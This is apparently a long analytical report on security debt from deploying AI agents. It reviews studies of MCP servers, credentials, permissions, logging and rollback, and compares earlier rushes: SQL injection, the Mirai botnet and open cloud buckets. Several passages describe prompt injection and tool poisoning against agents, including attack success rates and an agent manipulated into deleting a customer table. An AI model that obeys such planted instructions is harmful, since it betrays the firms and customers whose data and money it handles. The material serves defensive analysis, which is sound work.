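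It also counts only the firm's own losses. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) added other people's losses and found that these raise the best level of investment for society by at most 37% of the expected external loss. If customers stand to lose another $100,000 on average, that level is at most about $37,000 more than the firm would choose to spend.

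### Selling first and patching later

Vendors face a similar choice about when to release a product. In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million. A vendor therefore gains by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it later, when it can spread the cost of the patch over more customers.

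This isn't necessarily bad for customers, who get to use the product sooner. Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In a 2003 version of the paper that added a competitor, the firm whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs but also more investment in patches. So although competition pushes vendors to ship unfinished software, as Ross Anderson argued, it can also lead them to spend more on fixing it.

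The argument is weaker for agents because a vendor can't patch most control gaps. Atlassian or Microsoft can fix a flaw in its own code for every customer at once, but it can't decide for the retailer who should own an agent, which orders the agent needs to see or how large a refund should require approval. Each customer has to do that work separately, so most control gaps lack the easy repair that makes early release sensible. Safer default settings would save customers only some of the work.

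### Where the simple model breaks

In the monthly model, gaps are separate, equal and closable. None of these assumptions holds for agents, so counting gaps usually understates the debt.

Suppose ten of the retailer's agents share one key to the customer database, and each has a 0.2% chance a month of leaking it. With separate keys, each leak would cost $100,000, so leaks would cost $2,000 a month on average. With a shared key, any leak exposes the data that all ten agents can reach. If that costs $1 million, the average rises to about $20,000 a month. With twenty agents on the key, it would be about $80,000, because doubling the number of agents doubles both the chance of a leak and its cost. A shared key is also harder to replace, since doing so can break every agent that uses it, although one replacement fixes the problem for all of them.

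Security debt also builds up when agents depend on one another. Ten agents that can all message one another have 45 connections, and twenty have 190, any of which might carry a malicious instruction. Tukur and colleagues argue that debt in such systems spreads from where it began through agents, tools and shared memory. Hydari and colleagues describe an insurance company that ran separate agents for car, home and life policies one after another. Each handover added delay and another place to fail, and a change to one agent could mean checking the whole chain again. Having to repeat those checks can discourage a firm from closing security gaps it already knows about.

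Old agents can also acquire new gaps. The model of the retailer adds gaps only at launch, but managers tend to widen an agent's permissions over time, as the support manager did with the refund pilot. If each running agent gains one more gap every ten months, the retailer has 246 open gaps after a year at ten launches a month, instead of 180. Even if it then stopped launching agents, its existing 120 would add 12 gaps a month. With 250 agents, these new gaps would take up all the time of staff who can close 25 a month.

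A gap can also open without anyone at the company changing anything, which Hydari and colleagues call dependency drift. The retailer rents its agent's language model from an AI company, and when that company updates the model, the retailer's instructions may stop working. A limit enforced by the payment system would still apply after the update, but the agent might stop following one written in its prompt.

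Some weaknesses can't be closed with any current control. Prompt injection is the clearest example, because training only makes it less likely to succeed. If one of each agent's four gaps is of this kind, 120 of the retailer's 180 gaps will remain no matter how many security staff it hires. The term "debt" is misleading here, because the firm can't repay this part and can only limit the damage or retire the agent.

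Hydari and colleagues propose limiting the damage by sorting an agent's actions into three colours. Green actions, such as routing a support ticket, are easy to reverse, so the agent may take them alone. Yellow actions, such as scheduling a payment to a known supplier, are allowed only within fixed limits. Red actions, such as changing a production database, need a person's approval by default. These limits and approvals are a permanent cost, so they are part of the stochastic tax. Hydari and colleagues suggest adding up all such costs for each workflow and dividing by the number of completed transactions. If the retailer spends $2,500 a month supervising an agent that handles 5,000 refunds, the tax is 50 cents a refund. A manager who compares that with the wages saved may find that some agents were profitable only without supervision.

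## What is missing in agents already deployed

Outsiders can't count a company's control gaps, because its agents' logins, permissions and logs are private. But researchers can examine the MCP servers that agents connect to, since many of them answer requests from anywhere on the internet or have public code. This lets researchers measure some gaps well, though they can rarely tell which companies have them. Most of the evidence on other gaps, such as agents without an owner, comes from surveys, often paid for by companies that sell the missing controls.

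### Open connections

An MCP server that doesn't check who is calling will run its tools for anyone who finds its address. An attacker can then query a customer database without having to trick an agent.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible server addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a credential, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password.

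Not every open server is a company system or a danger. A server that offers public train times has no reason to ask for a login. When Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one that a company had meant for internal use let anyone query more than 5,000 of its records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The search engines also miss servers behind firewalls, where companies keep many of their internal systems. Those are harder to attack, but their builders may be more careless because they rely on the firewall.

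Using OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register a new program and choose the address that would receive a user's login code. An attacker who got a user to click a link and approve the request could then take over that user's session. But the researchers couldn't test some servers, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls, so the result may not hold for the best-protected company servers.

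In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026, for example by sending a document search tool a fragment of database code to see whether the server would run it. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. In a larger group of 640 servers, 687 tools appeared to let anyone run commands on the host machine without logging in.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. In one of Padilla's scans, only 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential at all. Three days later, 41.6% of the 464 were gone, which suggests that many were experiments and not business systems. But 32 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical were still there.

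### Why the measured rates differ

Other researchers have read the servers' code instead of contacting the servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for 31 suspicious patterns and found at least one in 15.21% of the servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports 27,123 findings from 10,121 servers, about eight times as many per server as Kraishan's scan. That analysis also covered combinations of tools that might each be harmless alone, such as one that writes a file and another that runs it.

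| Study | What the researchers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% asked for no credential |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth; 68 vulnerabilities |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | 15.21% had at least one finding |
| *Agent Smith in Action* | Code of 10,121 servers | 27,123 findings |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Counting every server without OAuth raises Zhou and colleagues' figure from 41% to about 70%, much closer to Padilla's. Sampling probably explains part of the remaining gap, because Padilla didn't test servers that answered with an authentication error and so left out some of the best protected. Kraishan's sample also differs, because half the servers in the registry have at most one star on GitHub, the site where developers share code, so many may have hardly any users. None of the four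 studies sampled companies.

The scanners' accuracy matters just as much. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them real. The scanner was right about 93% of the software components it flagged for lacking a fixed version, but only 17% of the command injections, in which an attacker runs their own commands on a server. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness, down from 11.1%, and most of these weaknesses are open connections. *Agent Smith in Action* checked 150 of its findings and confirmed 124 in an isolated test environment, so its higher count isn't simply the result of a worse scanner.

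Kraishan found no cases of tool poisoning, an attack often discussed by security researchers in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a tool's description. The sample was large enough that the true rate of openly worded poisoning in the registry is probably below 0.03%, though the scanner would miss disguised instructions. Padilla lists 47 of 414 servers under tool poisoning, but that category also includes tools that change during a session, and Padilla warns that the counts for each category are estimates, so Kraishan's result is better evidence of how common the textbook attack is. Most firms are more likely to have a problem with a server left open than with a poisoned one.

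### Shared and permanent credentials

A quick way to give an agent a credential is to paste a key into the settings file of its MCP server. The key may never expire, and anyone who copies the file can use it.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 keys and passwords in MCP settings files on public GitHub, of which only 2,117 were confirmed to work. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, notes that popular setup guides often tell people to put keys in these files. It also found that private repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain such secrets, so the public count probably misses most of them.

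Leaked keys tend to stay valid. GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key is usually a small job, but someone first has to find every program that uses it, and nothing appears to be wrong in the meantime.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 53% of more than 5,200 open-source servers relied on long-lived keys or tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells security for such credentials. Large vendors' products also allow long-lived keys. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, administrators can connect three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot with a long-lived key, which typically carries the access of a user or service account. Okta's figure doesn't measure how many customers do so, and none of these figures shows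 how often several agents share one key.

### Excess permissions

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the database access that 254 MCP servers request in their setup instructions with the access their code appears to need. It sorts access into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database. For 81.5% of the servers, the instructions requested a higher level than the code used. Forty-seven servers explicitly requested complete control, although 31 of those only read data and added rows.

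These are requests, and a careful company can grant less access. But the person installing the server has little reason to doubt the instructions, and a server with too much access works just as well as one with the right amount. The three levels also miss some excess access, since a server that needs one table but can read the whole database would count as having the right access.

Coding agents look better on a narrower measure. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found a security exposure in 15.4% of the coding agent setups it examined on public sites. The most common exposure, found in 9.8% of setups, was an MCP server without a fixed version, so an update could change what the agent connects to. Only 3.8% gave broad advance approval to use tools, and 2.5% gave broad rights to run commands. These figures are much lower than 81.5% partly because *Scanning the Harness* counted only sweeping grants,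 while Ma and colleagues counted any access the code didn't need.

### Missing logs and approval steps

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source programs that run a model and call MCP servers. Of these, 90.8% kept some kind of log, but 62.8% ran tools without asking a person first. One in five had neither an approval step nor a way to restrict which tools or servers the model could use. Software that companies build privately may differ.

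The high figure for logs doesn't show that they would be enough for an investigation, because Majeed and colleagues counted a program if it recorded any part of the process, such as the moment it connected to a server. An investigator would need a record of every request and result, and of which agent made each request. If the refund agent uses an employee's login, even a complete log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. When Ma and colleagues manipulated a reporting server into deleting a table of customer details, the database's log recorded an ordinary administrative command from a valid account.

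### Actions nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by how hard it would be to reverse a mistake. It put 62% in the lowest class, which is mainly for tools that only read, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, 57% were in the highest. These draft ratings may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 went up.

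Their experiments also show why a backup isn't enough. Restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased changes a colleague had made afterwards. Similarly, if the shop restored last night's customer database to reverse the agent's errors, it would lose the morning's orders.

Rollback is rare even in research. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep memory over time offer any way to roll back an agent's actions, and fewer still deal with effects outside the agent, such as a payment. In a survey by Rubrik, which sells rollback tools, 88% of respondents said they couldn't reverse agents' actions without disrupting their systems. That figure would include a company that can restore its data but needs a weekend of disruption to do it.

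### Unknown agents and abandoned pilots

A shadow agent on an employee's laptop may contact its model directly, not through a website that the security team monitors. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developers' working environments, where 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory, though the paper doesn't give the share. Developers are the employees most likely to install MCP servers, so the figure would be lower in an accounts department.

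Even a complete inventory goes out of date. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 that had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry has no mechanism for distinguishing them from takeovers, and the protocol doesn't notify companies that have already installed the server. A company that approved a server in June may be sending its data to a different host by September.

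The evidence on abandoned pilots comes from a single survey that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, did for the security company Cequence. SecurityInfoWatch reported that 30% of pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many of these had kept their credentials and access to live systems, but it didn't say how many. Outsiders can't count these agents, because an abandoned agent whose key still works looks much like one that is temporarily idle.

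### What firms report about themselves

Surveys can cover gaps that scans can't reach, such as ownership, but they measure what respondents believe about their own firms.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) | 445 people | 15% said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner | Zenity, which sells security for agents |
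| EMA, August 2026 | Number not given | 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's last 30 days; 33% used least privilege | Cequence, a security company |
| Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes | Not named |
| Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | 38% lacked clear ownership for monitoring AI | Splunk, part of Cisco, which sells monitoring software |

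Survey respondents describe their companies' security much more favorably when the questions are vague. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% could audit every action. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least moderately confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. The answers to the specific questions are probably more accurate, because a respondent has to think of a particular control before saying yes.

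Some of the alarming figures depend on how strictly terms are defined. EMA reported that 47% of firms couldn't reliably list all their agents, but that seems to include the 18% that keep the list by hand, and a firm with three agents can manage well with a spreadsheet. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 54% of organisations had between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, which counts an organisation with one the same as an organisation with 90. In the survey Zorz reports, 70% let AI do things that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, but this is only a gap if those things are riskier than, for example, routing a support ticket.

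The same survey has the most direct evidence that controls come late. In it, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. That figure covers all AI tools, not just agents, and doesn't show when, or whether, the safeguards were added. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

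### Why prompt injection is different

A firm can close most of these gaps now. It can require a login on a server, replace a permanent key, turn on full logging and revoke an old pilot's access. Security staff have done equivalent work for ordinary software for years. Prompt injection is the exception, because a firm can only limit what a misled agent can do.

Waghmare and Sufi analysed 949 recorded tests in which an attacker planted malicious instructions for an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The attacker succeeded in 47 of them, about 5%. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, 20 emails would give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. Newer models may resist better, but even at 0.5% an attacker would have about the same chance with 200 emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

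Ma and colleagues tested a program that limits the damage by checking each command before it reaches the database and blocking any above the permission level assigned to that server. With the reporting server set to read only, the program blocked the command to delete the customer table. The check added 28 millionths of a second to an average query. But it wouldn't stop a read-only server from reading the wrong customer's address.

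Human approval can cover some of what such a check misses. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded tests to calculate the effect of requiring approval, once the agent had read any data, for any tool that could send information outside. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks, and this rule would have required approval for all 29. A simpler rule, requiring approval for every change, would have caught 18, because it let the agent fetch web pages, and a web request can carry stolen data. The stricter rule would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs.

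For the refund agent, containment means that an attacker with complete control of the model still can't do much. Under its listed controls, a clerk must approve refunds above £100 and every refund after the fiftieth in an hour. A hijacked agent could therefore pay out at most £5,000 an hour without a clerk's approval, and only to cards that customers had already used. The shop still needs a separate limit on what the agent may put in an email, because refund caps don't protect customers' addresses.

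### Whether imitators have more gaps

If imitation leads to security debt, firms that adopted agents because their rivals had should have more security gaps than firms that adopted them based on their own evidence. None of these studies or surveys tests this. The scans don't show why a company set up a server, and often don't show which company it was. The surveys don't compare firms that copied their rivals with firms that didn't.

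Economist Enterprise comes closest to linking imitation with security gaps, because it attributes weak controls to competitive pressure. But 90% of its respondents said they were deploying too fast, which leaves few firms to compare them with. Okta found that organisations new to managing AI more often put innovation ahead of security, but that finding is about priorities rather than gaps, and newcomers aren't necessarily copying other companies.

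Kraishan compared servers by age and found that older ones had more findings, even after allowing for the size of their code. This doesn't necessarily mean that early adopters are more careless, because a company that deployed its first agent last month may have connected it to an old server with code from 2024.

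## Three earlier rushes: web applications, connected devices and cloud storage

Firms have previously rushed technology into use before its controls were ready, and three of those rushes are old enough to see what followed. In the late 1990s companies connected their databases to web pages. Over the next two decades manufacturers connected cameras, video recorders and home routers to the internet, and companies moved their files to storage rented from Amazon and its competitors. For each rush, this section covers why firms hurried, what they left out, how long attackers took to exploit the gaps on a large scale, who bore the losses, and what reduced the harm.

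### Web applications

Many websites mainly display and update information in a database. When a customer enters order number 1042 on an online shop's tracking page, a program inserts the number into a command, written in a language called SQL, that retrieves order 1042 from the database. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters the number followed by a command of their own, such as one that retrieves every customer's record. If the program inserts whatever it receives, the database gets a single piece of text, has no way to distinguish the programmer's command from the attacker's, and runs both.

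*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy, published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998, described SQL injection using the example of a phone directory. A page that looked up the owner of 5551212 would also run any command a visitor typed after the number. The visitor needed no password because the page sent the command over its own connection to the database. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) calls the article the first public discussion of the technique and identifies its author as Jeff Forristal.

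The article also included the fix, which is more reliable than any fix for prompt injection. A program can check that a phone number contains only digits. Better still, the programmer can store the command in the database in advance and pass it the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as something to look up, whatever it contains.

Many programmers ignored the fix for years, partly because they were in a hurry. rain.forest.puppy complained that every piece of software now had to be "web-enabled" and that many makers bundled a poor web server to achieve this. Complacency probably contributed too. A colleague had reported the problem to Microsoft, whose database the examples used, and according to the article, Microsoft replied that it wasn't a problem. Some customers couldn't apply the fix without rewriting their pages, which were in an older Microsoft format.

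Attackers took about ten years to exploit the flaw on a large scale. In February 2000, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) explained an attack on a security website through its forum software. Such attacks took skill and hit one site at a time until criminals automated them in 2008. The organisers of the Pwnie Awards, mock prizes for security successes and failures, noted an upsurge in attacks that had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

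The same flaw led to one of the largest thefts of card numbers on record. In late 2007 a group that included the American hacker Albert Gonzalez used SQL injection to get into the network of Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants. Over the following months the group reached the payment system and installed software that copied card details as they passed through. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. Prosecutors put the number of stolen cards at about 130 million, and the breach cost Heartland around $140 million, largely in settlements with the card companies. Banks had to replace cards, although they had no say in how Heartland built its website. Outside assessors had certified Heartland as meeting the card companies' security standard, so its certificate was poor evidence that its controls worked.

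By then programmers had been able to read about SQL injection for a decade, but reports of it had not declined. In *Quo Vadis?* (2011), Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda examined 39,081 entries from 1998 to 2009 in a public database of software flaws. They found 4,810 cases of SQL injection and 5,222 of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to pass malicious code to its visitors. Reports of both rose steeply from 2004 to 2006, then stayed at about the same level.

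When Scholte and colleagues examined the published attacks on 2,632 of these flaws, most used the simplest possible text, with no tricks for getting past a defence. In most cases the programmer had apparently written no check at all, which suggests that the easy flaws had not been fixed. The number of vulnerable applications, meanwhile, had grown. About nine in ten of the 3,021 applications with an SQL injection flaw had no Wikipedia entry, the researchers' test of popularity, and a growing share of reports concerned such obscure applications.

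Well-known applications did improve. Doyle and Walden's *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security* found that flaws per thousand lines of code in fourteen widely used open-source applications fell from 28.12 in 2006 to 19.96 in 2010. So the total stayed high mainly because newcomers kept making an old mistake. Neither study covers websites that companies write for their own use, like Heartland's, because flaws in those rarely reach a public database.

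Awareness campaigns hadn't solved the problem, and Scholte and colleagues concluded that the programming language or platform should make the mistake impossible. This has largely happened, because programmers now build most applications on frameworks, ready-made code that can keep commands and data apart. According to *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review by the security company NVISO, a programmer now almost has to make an extra effort to introduce an SQL injection flaw.

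OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten most serious web security risks every three or four years. Injection ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021, and fifth in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). These ranks are a rough guide because they are relative and OWASP keeps redrawing its categories. But the decline is probably real, because OWASP merged cross-site scripting into injection in 2021, which should have raised injection's rank. OWASP now describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

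One remaining flaw can do a lot of damage. Companies use Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer to exchange confidential files. In late May 2023, more than 24 years after the *Phrack* article, a criminal group called Cl0p exploited an SQL injection flaw that Progress didn't know about and copied files from a large number of customers within days. Progress quickly released a patch, but it came too late for most victims. Later tallies reached about 2,700 organisations and more than 90 million people, many of whom had no dealings with any company that ran MOVEit. BBC staff, for example, had personal data stolen because the broadcaster's payroll supplier used MOVEit.

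### Connected devices

Shoppers comparing security cameras can see the price and picture quality, but not whether every unit comes with the same password. Manufacturers competed on what shoppers could see. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* points out that makers often market such devices as "plug and play", which leads owners to assume that a working device is secure. Many makers left out unique passwords and automatic updates, and sold devices that accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet.

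Malicious software called Mirai began exploiting this on 1 August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs its growth from several sources, including records of its attempts to find new victims across a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. An infected device contacted random addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password combinations from a list of 62, many of them factory settings such as "admin" or "123456". If one worked, a separate program installed Mirai on the new device, which then joined the search.

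Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The number then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for some time before peaking at about 600,000 in late November, after one version also began to exploit a flaw in home routers. The manufacturers could have foreseen this, because an earlier botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control) called Carna had taken over 420,000 devices through default passwords, and its anonymous operator published the results in 2013.

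Owners had little reason to notice, because an infected camera usually kept working. Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped responding. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims in five months. One attack on the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs was 35 times larger than the average attack on the site. In October 2016, another attack disrupted Dyn, a company whose service helps browsers find websites, and cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attacker was probably targeting gaming services that relied on Dyn rather than these sites.

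The harm therefore fell far from the people who could have prevented it. Half of the victims were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices. The most frequently attacked victim was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company. Bursztein, one of the researchers, later wrote in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the attacker confessed to taking $10,000 from another Liberian internet provider to put its competitors out of action.

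By the end of February 2017 the number of devices infected with Mirai had dropped to about 100,000. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that some internet providers had stepped in, since the reductions were concentrated in a few networks, such as Telefónica Colombia's, where infections fell by 98.5%. Deutsche Telekom offers the clearest example of a quick repair. In November 2016 a buggy version of Mirai knocked about 900,000 of its customers' routers offline by attacking the system used to manage them remotely. Deutsche Telekom used that same system to send out a fix that required little from customers, but most camera makers had no such way to update their devices.

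Laws followed slowly. California has required connected devices to have unique passwords, or to make the owner set one, since January 2020. The UK introduced a similar rule for consumer products in April 2024, more than seven years after Mirai. It also requires makers to tell buyers how long they will supply security updates, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of most products with digital components to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings and support them with updates, normally for at least five years.

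These rules don't fix the devices already in people's homes, and newer botnets don't depend only on default passwords. One called Aisuru keeps exploiting new flaws in device software. In March 2026, American authorities seized the control servers of Aisuru and several other botnets. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known servers survived, but within four months it had more than twice as many known servers as before the operation. Censys used a public list of servers reported by volunteers, so some of the growth may come from better reporting. Still, arresting operators and seizing servers doesn't reduce the supply of insecure devices.

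### Cloud storage

Amazon began renting out storage in 2006. A customer creates a "bucket", which works like a folder with its own web address, and decides who may list, read or change the files in it. Companies switched because this was cheaper and easier than running their own storage servers. A programmer could now set up storage without the skilled administrator who used to configure the servers, and often nobody else checked the permissions. A wrong setting on an office server behind a firewall might expose a file to colleagues, but in a bucket it could expose the file to the whole internet.

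In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) measured how often cloud storage buckets were left open to the public. They generated about 8.8 million possible bucket names from dictionary words, internet address records and links on popular websites, and found that 240,461 of the buckets existed. Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of those buckets, read at least some files in 11.4%, and add files to 2.7%. They tested whether they could add files by trying to leave one that explained the problem to the owner.

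Some buckets are public on purpose, because companies use them to serve pictures for their websites. More than half of the files in public buckets were JPEG images. Continella and colleagues judged files by their names alone, to avoid reading private data. They found what looked like database copies in 249 buckets, under 1% of the readable ones, and encryption keys or financial records in fewer. The share of buckets that exposed secrets was therefore much lower than 14%.

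Searching for easily guessed names misses many buckets. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2023) used password-cracking methods to predict less obvious names. Their system found 5.8 times as many buckets where strangers could change or delete files as earlier techniques did. According to *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), both teams found thousands of public buckets with sensitive data, including national defence documents.

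When anyone can write to a storage bucket, people other than its owner are at risk. In February 2018 attackers used such a bucket to add code to a *Los Angeles Times* website that made visitors' computers mine cryptocurrency. Continella and colleagues found 191 websites that attackers could have altered through a bucket, including a national newspaper's home page.

Older versions of MongoDB, a popular database program, accepted connections from any machine without a password unless the customer changed the settings. In 2015 the founder of Shodan, a search engine for connected machines, counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases. In January 2017 criminals began wiping them and leaving ransom notes, and within a couple of weeks they had hit more than 27,000. Many of the attackers hadn't kept a copy of the data, so owners who paid them got nothing back.

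In 2019, a former Amazon employee breached Capital One's cloud storage, even though the bank hadn't left its buckets open to the public. The attacker used a badly configured firewall on one of the bank's cloud servers to obtain the server's temporary credentials. Those credentials gave access to far more storage than the firewall needed, including records of about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. With least privilege, the same attack would have exposed very little. Regulators fined the bank $80 million, and the bank paid $190 million to settle customers' claims.

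Warnings about open buckets had little visible effect. A security researcher published the first scan in 2011. eWeek's *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad ‘Bucket’ Settings* reported that the security company Rapid7 advised customers to check their buckets from outside. In July 2017 Amazon emailed the owners of public buckets, but a scan by Continella and colleagues the following year still found tens of thousands of public buckets. Nobody measured the same buckets before and after the emails, so the emails may have helped somewhat.

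In November 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks public access to a bucket regardless of its other permissions, but customers had to know about it and turn it on. Three years later, *Cloud security breaches and vulnerabilities 2021 in review* (christophetd, 2021) still listed a series of leaks from badly configured buckets. In April 2023 Amazon made the block automatic for new buckets. A customer who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block before granting access, which makes accidental exposure much less likely. Buckets created before then kept their old settings.

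### The three rushes compared

| | Web applications | Connected devices | Cloud storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms hurried | To sell online and offer "web-enabled" products | To sell cheap, convenient gadgets | To avoid buying and running servers |
| What they left out | Separation of commands from visitors' text | Unique passwords, limits on remote login, updates | Checks on who could open files, narrow permissions |
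| Public warning | 1998 | 2013 | 2011 for buckets, 2015 for databases |
| Mass exploitation | 2008 | 2016 | 2017 for databases; buckets leaked one at a time |
| Who paid | Heartland, banks, people whose data leaked | Distant websites and their users | People whose records leaked, owners of wiped databases, Capital One |
| What reduced the harm | Frameworks that prevent the mistake | Internet providers, automatic router updates, then laws | A default that blocks public access |
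| What remains | Rare flaws such as the one in MOVEit | Millions of old devices | Older buckets and excessive permissions |

The time from warning to mass exploitation seems to shrink, from about ten years to three and then to less than two. A plausible reason is ZMap, a program that researchers at the University of Michigan released in 2013. It could contact every ordinary internet address from a single computer in under an hour, which made open machines much easier to find. But the trend rests on only three cases and a debatable choice of starting dates. Measured from the first release of MongoDB in 2009, mass exploitation of the databases took about eight years to begin. In each rush, attackers arrived in force once somebody had automated the search for victims, largely regardless of when the warning came.

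### Flaws in the product and mistakes in the settings

When a maker ships a flaw, every copy of the product has it. MOVEit customers couldn't have found the SQL injection flaw by checking their settings, and could do little until Progress released a patch. Owners of the cameras Mirai infected also depended on the makers, and on some models they couldn't change the factory password even if they knew about it. A maker can fix such a flaw only if it has a way to deliver the repair.

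Amazon's buckets were private by default, so each open bucket resulted from somebody's decision. An employee might have opened a whole bucket because it was the quickest way to send a file to a supplier. Some options were also easy to misread. Amazon let customers grant access to "authenticated users", which sounds like a company's own staff but meant anyone with an Amazon cloud account. Continella and colleagues found 1,647 buckets that gave this group some kind of permission.

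A secure default was therefore not enough for buckets, because it protected only customers who never needed to share anything. The block that Amazon added later protects customers who make mistakes while changing other settings. MongoDB is an intermediate case, because the maker chose an open default, but customers put the databases on the internet, and many never upgraded after the default changed.

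Security misconfiguration has also become a bigger problem for web applications. It rose from fifth place on OWASP's 2021 list to second in 2025, which OWASP attributes to software relying more on configuration. Frameworks removed many coding mistakes but gave customers more settings to get wrong. Of the three rushes, cloud storage is the closest match for AI agents, because customers are also responsible for closing most of the control gaps in agents.

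### Imitation or plain demand

The studies of these rushes measured flaws and attacks, not firms' reasons for adopting the technology, so the evidence on imitation is indirect. It is strongest for the web. rain.forest.puppy described makers adding web features to products of every kind, which looks like a fashion. A retailer also had a reason to match a rival's online shop even if it doubted that selling online would pay. The many obscure, vulnerable applications could have come from late imitators who copied the visible part of a website without the checks behind it, or just as easily from inexperienced programmers who each had a good use for a website.

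Demand explains the device rush better than imitation does. Households wanted to see their front door from their phone, and a manufacturer didn't need to watch its rivals to know that cheap cameras would sell. Imitation explains the cloud storage rush even less well, because the savings were real and a company could work them out for itself. Yet that rush produced tens of thousands of open buckets. Security debt can therefore build up without imitation, as long as a new technology is useful and quick to set up, and the people who leave out the controls don't face the consequences until later.

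Copying also spread the flaws themselves, because companies reused code to save work, whatever their reason for entering the market. In 1998 Microsoft's web server came with a demonstration site that let visitors read other files on the same drive, and many companies left it on their public servers. Device makers often build on a software kit from the company that supplies their chips, and may not check what is in it. Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005, and links some of them to such kits. The owner of a camera can't replace Boa, and the company whose name is on the camera may not know it is there.

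### Contactless cards, a rollout that went well

These three rushes are famous because they went badly, so we can't tell from them alone how often a rush leads to mass incidents. Contactless bank cards are a useful comparison. A thief can use one without knowing the PIN, which seems like an obvious control gap. British banks introduced the cards in 2007, and use grew quickly after London's buses began accepting them in 2012 and the Underground in 2014. Shops had a strong reason to follow one another, because customers used to tapping dislike queuing behind people who don't. Yet fraud on contactless payments has stayed at a penny or two in every £100 spent, well below the rate for cards in general.

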